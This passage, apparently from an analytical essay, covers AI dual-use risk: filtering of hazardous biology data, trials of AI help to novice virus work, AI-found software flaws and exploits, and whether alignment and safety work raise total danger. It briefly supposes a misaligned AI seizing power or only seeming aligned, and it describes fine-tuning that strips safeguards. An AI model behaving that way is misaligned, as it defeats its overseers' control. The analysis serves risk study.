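The most impressive result was how well the filtering held up under further training. The researchers further trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the kind the filter had removed. The filtering still limited what the models learned after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated text didn't give the models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid safeguards that had been added after a model's original training. A company could therefore remove one of those safeguards by accident while adapting a model for its own business.

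These results support the error view, since the filter took few resources and removed little that most people would miss. But some users lose more than others. One of the six topics in the test of hazardous knowledge is the use of viruses to carry genes into cells, which is how the gene therapy Zolgensma works. A model without this knowledge is just as useful to a lawyer but noticeably less useful to someone developing gene therapies.

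For models that stay on a company's own computers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving out knowledge that is both useful and dangerous, storing it in a separate database and opening the database only to users the company trusts. Those users would still get the benefit, even though the knowledge itself can't be split into a useful part and a dangerous part. This doesn't work for open-weight models, which people can run without the company's involvement.

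Filtering has other limits. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and weren't meant to compete with the best models of their size, let alone the leading systems of 2026. The durability test used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, so it doesn't show how well they would withstand a well-funded group. The filtered models could also make good use of hazardous facts when the researchers supplied them. Adding other safeguards helped, but no tested combination stopped every attack.

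They answer the problem of supplied facts by arguing that anyone able to find the information with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model would add little. That is fair if the person understands what they find, but a beginner may not, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult material to beginners.

### A genome model with some viruses missing

Evo 2 learns from DNA roughly the way a language model learns from text. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, built it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities. NVIDIA says the larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion letters of genetic code from every major branch of life. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, for example in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also write new sequences as long as a small genome.

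Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of its training data to make misuse harder, according to the Progress Educational Trust. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 does poorly on these viruses, and no better than chance on some tasks. It remains useful for studying cancer genes and crops, but is presumably less useful for developing vaccines.

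They also released the whole system, including the parameters, training code and data, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Other researchers can therefore train it further, which can add considerably to its capabilities. *Evo 2*, the Arc Institute's review of the model's first year, describes how further training on viruses that infect bacteria led to new, working viruses of that kind. ScienceBlog gives the number as 16, or about 5.6 per cent of the designs. The viruses suppressed their target bacteria and did not affect unrelated strains, so they might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

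These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the project is a good example of the benefits of open release. It also shows that developers who leave data out of an open model can't control what others train it on after release.

Filtering Evo 2's training data may not have fully removed the dangerous knowledge in the first place. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that the model still held about as much information relevant to harmful tasks as an unfiltered model. This is likely because viruses depend on the cells they infect, so a model that learns about the cells also learns something about the viruses. The paper adds that Evo 2's predictions are too weak and unreliable to be easily weaponized today.

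### Whether AI can teach a beginner to do the work

Aum Shinrikyo had money, recruits and some trained scientists, but it killed far fewer people than it hoped to. If practical skill is the main obstacle to biological weapons, information from a language model may not matter much. Test scores still gave reason to worry, because by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94 per cent of virologists on practical questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes this result in an account of a trial designed to test whether such ability helps people in a real laboratory.

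In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves tasks resembling the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with some of the companies' safety filters turned off. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

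The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. AI could have cut a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters, or it could have more than doubled it. Data on partial progress add a little evidence. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and a combined estimate found that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. The models of 2025 may have helped somewhat, but they didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist.

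AI seems to help much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also attempted. The AI models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. The study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial, because the researchers randomly assigned only 47 participants and the other 10 alternated between having AI and not having it.

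Writing a plan falls somewhere between the two, and the evidence on it is mixed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had specialists grade attack plans by non-experts and confirmed a substantial benefit from AI only for radiological weapons.

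A reanalysis of the laboratory trial casts doubt on the simplest reading of this evidence, that AI supplies knowledge but a lack of practical skill still protects everyone. At one point the participants had to make a choice that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and since only 12 of them went on to succeed at the bench, poor practical skill seemed to be the problem. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, went through the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. So up to 41 per cent of the people who had a chance at the practical step succeeded, compared with 21 per cent on the original count.

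The AI models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. They can't be sure, because some participants who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway.

The null result is less reassuring for two other reasons. First, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Second, the trials recruited beginners, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers.

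Between 2025 and 2026, models got better at reading sequences, following long procedures and understanding badly worded questions. These improvements also made them better at helping people recreate viruses, though nobody set out to do that. A student learning to make gene therapies needs exactly the same help. A developer could make a model refuse to discuss particular viruses, but could hardly remove its ability to teach laboratory work and still sell a good biology tutor.

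### Facts and the ability to work them out

Filtering works best on specific facts. It removes facts that build on deep understanding and leaves the understanding itself, so Nielsen's claim that such understanding is always dual use can be true even if filters work well. But a model with enough understanding might infer the missing facts.

Suppose a filter removes 20 facts that a dangerous project requires, and the model has the same independent chance p of inferring each one from the information it retains. The chance that it recovers all 20 is p²⁰. If the filter had removed only 5 required facts, the chance of recovering them all would be p⁵.

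| Chance of working out each fact | All 5 facts | All 20 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Removing 20 facts gives almost perfect protection with the weakest model in the table, but the strongest model would usually recover all of them. A developer who tested the filter only on the weak model could not foresee this, because the protection stays strong through a long stretch of model improvement and then fails quite quickly. O'Brien and colleagues used small models, so we can infer little from their results about where a leading model would fall in such a table.

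Real facts aren't independent, so one good inference may lead to several others. But some facts about living things have to be measured in experiments and can't be inferred. Filters should stay effective longest for these facts, as long as the model can't look them up, but an AI agent with internet access often can.

A failed experiment in *Deep Ignorance* may be an early sign that models can fill in gaps in their knowledge. The paper tested replacing hazardous documents with false ones, on the theory that a misinformed model would be even safer than an ignorant one. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents, though wrong, taught the models enough about the subject to guess well. However, guessing well on a test is much easier than making a weapon, and the effect may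 come from the style of the questions.

Narrow hazards can be separated fairly well from a technology's useful parts. People can have mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and a model that can't discuss certain viruses still works well for nearly everyone. In these cases, the view that existential risks come from avoidable mistakes is mostly right, at least for technologies that remain controlled by people who want the danger removed.

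General reasoning is different because it has no separate dangerous part to remove. The same is true of finding software flaws, which defenders do to fix them and attackers do to exploit them. A company could make its model worse at reasoning, but reasoning is most of what its customers pay for.

A defender of the error view could answer that people don't need to put everything into one system. Evo 2 can assess a mutation in a cancer gene but can't plan a project or write a letter, and a set of similarly narrow tools might deliver much of what people want from AI in medicine. This would work technically, and each tool would be easier to filter than a model trained on most of the internet. But separate tools would be less convenient than a single assistant that does everything, so companies would face the same commercial pressure that led them to choose agents over tools.

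## Whether defence can keep up with attack

An AI model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, because both need the same skill. The strongest reply to the capability view is that defenders benefit too, so even a thoroughly dual-use capability can leave people safer if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The outcome depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how much money and time it takes to attack with a technology compared with defending against it.

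The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues from history that this balance seldom shifts much. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, Tabarrok points out that attackers and defenders in computing and biology have both become far more capable over the past century, yet attacks haven't become more common relative to how much people use the technology. He thinks AI may turn out the same way. One reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict, which Tabarrok also uses as evidence, don't measure the balance. Deaths can stay low even when the balance strongly favours attack. For example, there is no good defence against a large nuclear attack, but no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, probably partly because states fear retaliation.

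### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens, and why, when attackers and defenders both invest more, as they would if AI made everyone's work cheaper. Their simplest example is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France left its border with Belgium out of the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defenders might have done much better.

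Software flaws follow a similar pattern. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers don't is called a zero day. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D. If each side's discoveries are random and independent of the other's, the attacker ends up with an average of

A × (N − D) / N

zero days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender missed. With 10 flaws, if each side finds 5, the defender misses half of them, and so the attacker has 2.5 zero days on average.

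| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Attacker's zero days, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, extra effort to find flaws helps the attacker, because the two sides usually find different ones. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, extra effort helps the defender, because fewer remain that the defender hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions and possibly in drone swarm attacks, but probably not in missile defence.

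The average is a useful measure for a company that loses some data in each break-in, but it makes the defender's position look better than it is if one break-in is enough to do serious harm. In that case, the last column is more useful. It assumes that each side finds exactly the number of flaws shown, so the attacker has no zero day only if both sides happen to find the same flaws. The chance of that stays small until the defender has found everything.

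The model also leaves out three things that matter a great deal in practice:

- Two sides that use similar tools may find similar flaws. If both find the same 5, the attacker has no zero days at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might have this effect, which would favour defence.
- Programmers keep adding new flaws. Defenders can finish the job only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.
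- Finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Suppose each side finds 9 of the 10 flaws, but users have installed fixes for only 5. The attacker then has 9 × 5/10, or 4.5, usable flaws, which is more than anywhere in the table.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 2026 AI had made software flaws very easy to find. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. About 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them, so Anthropic expected the search to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all.

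Fixing software flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes discovery as easy to scale up, and identifies the bottleneck as checking flaws, deciding which matter most and patching them. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, adds disclosure, because someone has to tell the developers about a flaw before they can fix it. This delay is the third thing the model omits, and it favours attackers, who can use a flaw without waiting for anyone else.

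Some developers have kept up surprisingly well. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But a patch protects only the computers that have it, and AI is also getting better at exploiting flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the new model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model had written exploits for 166 with the same research tools. An organization that takes weeks to install an update therefore runs a bigger risk than it used to.

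### Proving that the flaws are gone

Defenders would not have to win this race if they could show that a program had no flaws of a certain kind. Formal verification does this with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The proof covers every input within stated limits, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs it tries. Formal verification used to take experts years, so hardly anyone did it for everyday software.

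Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs, which Anthropic produced with a company called Theorem, show that 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries will finish without crashing or misusing memory. In terms of the model, the defender has reached the bottom row of the table for that kind of flaw, without having to know how many flaws there were.

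The guarantee applies only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program that never crashes could still send private data to the wrong person. Proofs also depend on the software underneath the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that random testing of a verified compression program found a memory error in the runtime software it relied on, which the proof, though sound, did not cover.

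Even so, proofs help defenders in a way that patches can't, because attackers gain nothing by searching harder for a flaw that doesn't exist. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, whose prediction Willison (2025) discusses, expects AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream, partly because AI-written code would benefit so much from it. If programmers routinely proved new code correct, they would add far fewer flaws. But the 123 libraries are a very small part of the world's software, and most organizations will be running older code for a long time.

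### Giving defenders a head start

Developers have also tried to let defenders use the strongest models first. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers in April 2026. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber available only to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. OpenAI rated its abilities "Critical" under the company's safety framework, one level above its predecessor. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

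These releases are a form of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time before strong offensive abilities become widely available.

Under this model, even a short head start could be valuable to defenders. Suppose they use a new tool to find and fix 9 of 10 flaws while attackers, with older tools, find only 2. The attackers then have 0.2 zero days on average. When they later get the same tool and find 9 flaws, they have 0.9 on average if their discoveries are independent of the defenders', and none if the tool leads them to the same 9. The benefit lasts after the head start ends because the flaws remain fixed. GPT-6 Cyber has already produced benefits of this kind. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in the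 Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

A head start helps defenders much less if they find flaws without fixing them. It also helps the approved customers most. A small hospital or town council is unlikely to be one of them, so it will benefit only if it installs the patches that others produce.

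### What attackers have done so far

The expected wave of attacks did not come for several months. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but experts had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Developers had originally made much of that software for organizations to test their own defences. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

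None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. The NCSC thought standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The thousands of flaws AI had recently found seem to have mattered less than old problems such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections, which an agent can now find in minutes.

This is good evidence for the error view, since the victims could have protected themselves without giving up their computers. It is limited, however, because the agents' attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, and an agency that studies detected attacks will learn least about stealthy ones. The NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter. On 1 December it issued a stronger warning after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarizes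 the advice to organizations as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours.

The victims had also neglected basic precautions that security experts have recommended for many years and that many organizations still don't take. Those organizations escaped harm partly because attackers had limited time and concentrated on richer or easier targets. An agent that costs little to run can try every target. Cheaper attacks also increase the number of people who can carry them out, which raises the total risk even if each attacker is no more dangerous than before.

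Defenders can't simply respond with agents of their own. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a post in which Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains why. Chismon borrows security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defending agent has no such signal and has to act on the systems it is protecting, where a bad patch or firewall rule could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

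Chismon thinks the imbalance may be temporary, and the NCSC is developing automated defences for government networks and critical infrastructure. His argument still shows that AI can give attackers and defenders the same skill but help one side more than the other.

### Viruses spread faster than vaccines

A software patch has a great advantage over a vaccine because copying it costs almost nothing. Once a browser company has written a fix, it can send it to every user over the internet. A vaccine has to go through trials first, since doctors give it to healthy people. Then factories have to make billions of doses and health workers have to deliver them, while the virus multiplies inside the people it infects.

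If a new virus has infected 100 people and the number doubles every week, it will have infected more than 800 million after 23 weeks, a little over five months. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the first few months are still decisive. Covid-19 vaccines were rolled out exceptionally fast, yet the first large vaccination campaigns began about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

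Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can't represent this problem, because it treats a conflict as a single round in which both sides use everything they have. In a pandemic, the order of events matters as much as the total effort. Even a perfect vaccine that arrives in the second year can't help people who died in the first. Defenders may also have no equivalent of permanently fixing the last flaw in a piece of software, because somebody who can redesign a virus might be able to get round a vaccine made for the old version.

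Faster research would shorten only part of the wait for a vaccine, so slowing the virus also helps. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time in the example from one week to three, about 20,000 people would have caught the virus after 23 weeks instead of 800 million. These measures don't depend on knowing which virus is coming, so people can prepare them before anyone has made or discovered it.

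### The example of fire

People already protect themselves from fire in this way. As Nielsen points out, nobody tries to make matches that can't burn down houses. Societies accept that anyone can start a fire, and they change the surroundings instead, with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire services. These measures work against arsonists as well as careless smokers, so this kind of defence helps whether the danger comes from avoidable mistakes or from the capabilities themselves.

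Protecting people from fire is expensive. Nielsen writes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, or over $900 per person. The figure comes from *Total Cost of Fire in the United States*, a 2017 study by Jun Zhuang and three colleagues. A "total cost" may include fire damage as well as spending on safety, so the amount spent on protection could be lower. The figure still gives a rough idea of what a rich country will pay to make a common, dangerous ability tolerable.

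Nielsen suggests that people could protect buildings from disease on a similar scale. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that laboratory space secure enough for work on dangerous germs costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco. Both are very roughly $1,000 per square foot, which suggests that much cleaner indoor air is affordable. A more speculative idea, from the biotechnology executive Hannu Rajaniemi, is a wearable device that would detect threats in the environment and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time.

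The comparison with fire has two weaknesses. The first is that an attacker, unlike a fire, can look for gaps in the protection, and might choose a germ that spreads in a way filtered air doesn't stop. The second, more serious weakness is motivation. Countries pay for fire safety because fires are frequent and mostly small, so people can see the danger and learn which precautions work. Nielsen expects the incentive to protect buildings against disease to appear if biological disasters become common or severe enough, but the first severe one might be the disaster that the protection was supposed to prevent.

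Markets are unlikely to fill the gap, because safety is often an undersupplied public good, as Nielsen (2023) calls it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. A restaurant that cleans its air also protects people its customers meet later, but those people don't pay the restaurant. This is why governments require sprinklers and fire exits rather than leaving them to each owner's judgement.

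### The speed of institutions

Fire also illustrates Nielsen's point that threats can appear faster than institutions respond. A person can start a fire in a second, while a fire code takes years to write and decades to reach most buildings. If AI speeds up discovery but not politics, the gap should widen.

Computer security in 2026 partly supports this claim. Within months, finding flaws became much faster. Repairs also sped up where a single developer controls the software and can update it directly, as Mozilla does with Firefox. Progress was slowest where thousands of separate organizations each had to act, and attackers had the most success there. So the speed of defence seems to depend mainly on how many people have to cooperate before it works, and vaccination and building safety both need a great many people to cooperate.

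A forum post, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, is more optimistic. It compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to predictions that civilization would collapse as oil ran out. Oil prices rose, but civilization did not collapse. Damaging attacks might similarly lead people to spend more on defence until attacks become less worthwhile. This is plausible for computer crime, where victims usually survive and can restore their data from backups. It is little reassurance about an engineered pandemic, because the adjustment depends on people surviving and having time to respond.

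Nielsen's claim is strongest for defences that people organize after a threat appears. A sprinkler works in seconds because the slow institutional work of requiring and installing it happened years earlier. Clean air and stocks of good masks could work the same way against a new virus. Governments would have to pay for them before the virus appeared, but institutions would not need to move as fast as technology.

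## Whether making a technology safer lowers the total danger

People tend to use a technology more when it is made safer, and its makers may dare to build a more powerful version. Sprinklers and clean air don't have this side effect, because they protect people without making fires or viruses more useful. Whether correcting a mistake leaves people safer, as proponents of the error view assume, therefore depends partly on how people respond.

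A rough measure of total danger is the danger of each use multiplied by the amount of use. If engineers halve the danger of each use and people then use the technology three times as much, the total rises by half. In aviation the total has clearly fallen, because passenger numbers have grown by much less than the more than fiftyfold increase needed to cancel out the fall in deaths per passenger. AI is harder to judge, because safety work may change how powerful the systems are as well as how many people use them, and one very powerful system could do more harm than millions of weak ones.

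### Safety that sells

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and it quickly learned from users to write racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better training methods. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. RLHF makes a model less likely to embarrass its maker and more likely to do what customers want. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies have commercial reasons to pay for it.

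Nielsen objects to safety work because it makes AI easier to sell, not because it fails. Easier sales speed up the development of systems that could uncover dangerous technologies, while nobody earns much by protecting people from those technologies. Nielsen accepts that a superintelligence might escape human control, but regards this as one case of the wider problem of destructive power that people can't defend against. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to solve that wider problem. As Nielsen notes, a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open-weight language model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic viruses.

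Customers also influence which kinds of safety companies provide. The deputy head of safety at a major airline told Nielsen that rear-facing seats would make flying very slightly safer, but that airlines won't install them because passengers hate them.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, discussed its effects in a 2023 essay that Nielsen found "thoughtful but unconvincing". The case for such work depends on what would have happened without it. Companies wanted models that follow instructions, so somebody would probably have developed a similar method soon, and safety researchers may have sped this up only slightly. Those researchers also needed models that roughly do as they are told before they could study harder problems. Holding back an easy improvement might even be risky, because people would underestimate their models until someone applied it, and would then have less time to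 adapt.

Nielsen's description of the market helps this defence. If companies would have paid for RLHF anyway, the researchers who feared extinction did little to speed up AI or to make it safer. The criticism is therefore weakest against safety work that companies would not otherwise fund, such as looking for hidden misbehaviour that no customer has complained about. Nielsen does not estimate how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of alignment research, so it is hard to say whether the harm exceeds the benefit.

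### Obedient systems and bad users

Alignment might also increase the danger after a system is finished. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI superior to people in virtually all cognitive abilities. A misaligned AGI might seize power for its own purposes, but an aligned one would do what its controllers wanted, and they might want to seize power themselves. To carry out a long plan, they would need a system that reliably follows their instructions, so alignment would help make misuse on that scale possible.

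Friederich argued earlier that this danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree because they think the danger depends on whose goals the system shares. If an AGI were aligned with everyone's interests, its controllers could not use it to exploit anyone. They also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match people's present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the system's goals change as people's goals do. A dynamically aligned system is easier to misuse because it will follow its controllers if they adopt a new and worse plan. A statically aligned system is harder to misuse in this way, but it may become misaligned when people's goals change.

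They think the trade-off is likely in practice, because developers can use the same training methods to instil almost any goal. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a variant of RLHF in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A government that controlled a developer could use such methods to make a model loyal to itself. An AGI whose goals included resisting misuse might be able to do so, but customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers also want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct its goals, and the wrong people could exploit that.

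Some safety work seems to avoid the problem. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, so it could make misuse harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no similarly direct way for it to cause a misuse catastrophe, although it could preserve a goal that developers chose badly.

Alignment can lower the total danger even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose that it cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 5 per cent but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2 to 10 per cent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 22 to 15 per cent. If the chance of misuse rose to 20 per cent instead, the total would be 24 per cent, slightly higher than the original 22. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

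The comparison also assumes that somebody builds the AGI either way. If a system were obviously disobedient, few people would buy it, so without alignment research there might be no AGI for some time, which would strengthen Nielsen's criticism. But developers can release a system that only seems aligned, as the experiments on hidden misbehaviour suggest. In that case, better alignment could remove a danger that would not have stopped people from buying the system.

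### How rivals use up a safety gain

Safety work can backfire even if every user is careful and the improvement is real. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology:

1. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.
2. The states see each other's levels and decide at the same time whether to wait or deploy the technology. They can deploy any version up to the limit of their knowledge.
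3. The strongest version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3, the technology is perfectly safe.
4. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. The number e, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between them. Both would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

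In one example, e is 0.3, and one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Deploying a version one level below a state's limit carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. With the example's other settings, the overall chances are as follows.

| Risk each time a state deploys its strongest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, but if the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker version | 4% |
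| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits, but if the laggard catches up, both deploy their strongest | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their strongest version | 17% |
| 10% | Both deploy their strongest version | 11% |
| 6% | Both deploy their strongest version | 6% |

If engineers cut the risk of the strongest version from 22 to 16 per cent, this race would become more than four times as dangerous, because both states would start using a version they had been avoiding. Further cuts would reduce the danger, but even at 6 per cent the race would be more dangerous than it was at 22 per cent.

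Making a technology safer raises the total danger if the improvement leads states to use a version they have been avoiding but is too small to offset the extra risk they then take. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise limits this effect to cases where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If they already are, any improvement lowers the danger. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will deploy their strongest versions anyway. Reducing enmity never increases the danger in this model.

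Autonomous weapons may be a real case of safety improvements raising the total danger. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest improvement in safety might persuade generals that the weapons were safe enough to field, even though serious risks remained.

Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the model so that a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, when more than two states were racing, and when no version was perfectly safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result from Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms, in which a race can continue forever if risk is low but not if it is high.

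Other assumptions matter more. One is that the states know exactly how risky each version is and how much their rival knows. Real governments may misjudge both, and if they are already taking too much risk because they underestimate it, better safety will help. The proof for two evenly matched states also assumes that the weaker version is fairly safe and moderately effective, so that the states have a good reason to settle for it. The model shows that a safety improvement can backfire, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

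Experiments support the broader idea that competition, and not only ignorance, makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits another of Stafford and colleagues' results, that a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning may be more reckless than two evenly matched rivals. However, this is evidence about racing, not about how people would respond to a safer technology.

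### The climber who is sure to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a more sweeping argument that needs neither bad users nor rivals. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so it would be kinder not to give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

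- Certain Failure: a safety failure will happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Comparison: safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
- Common Decency: people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

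If all four claims are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the conclusion is hard to accept. They don't apply the argument to safety in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject Certain Failure because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. They also argue that even if AI strengthened protection and danger equally, chance fluctuations would sooner or later make the danger exceed the protection.

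Supporters of mitigation reject Getting Worse. They would limit the damage an AI system can do when it fails, as a net under the climber limits the harm from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation faces the same obstacles, and that reversing damage is often harder than preventing it.

Holists reply that it is wrong to focus on the first failure, because people may learn from it or the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm. The best holist objection is an example in the paper itself. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though it makes the first attack much larger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the future of AI is less certain than this, and that destroying the village might lead the town to take precautions. But they also doubt that people would learn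 from AI failures fast enough to keep up, so they can't rely much on the town's precautions.

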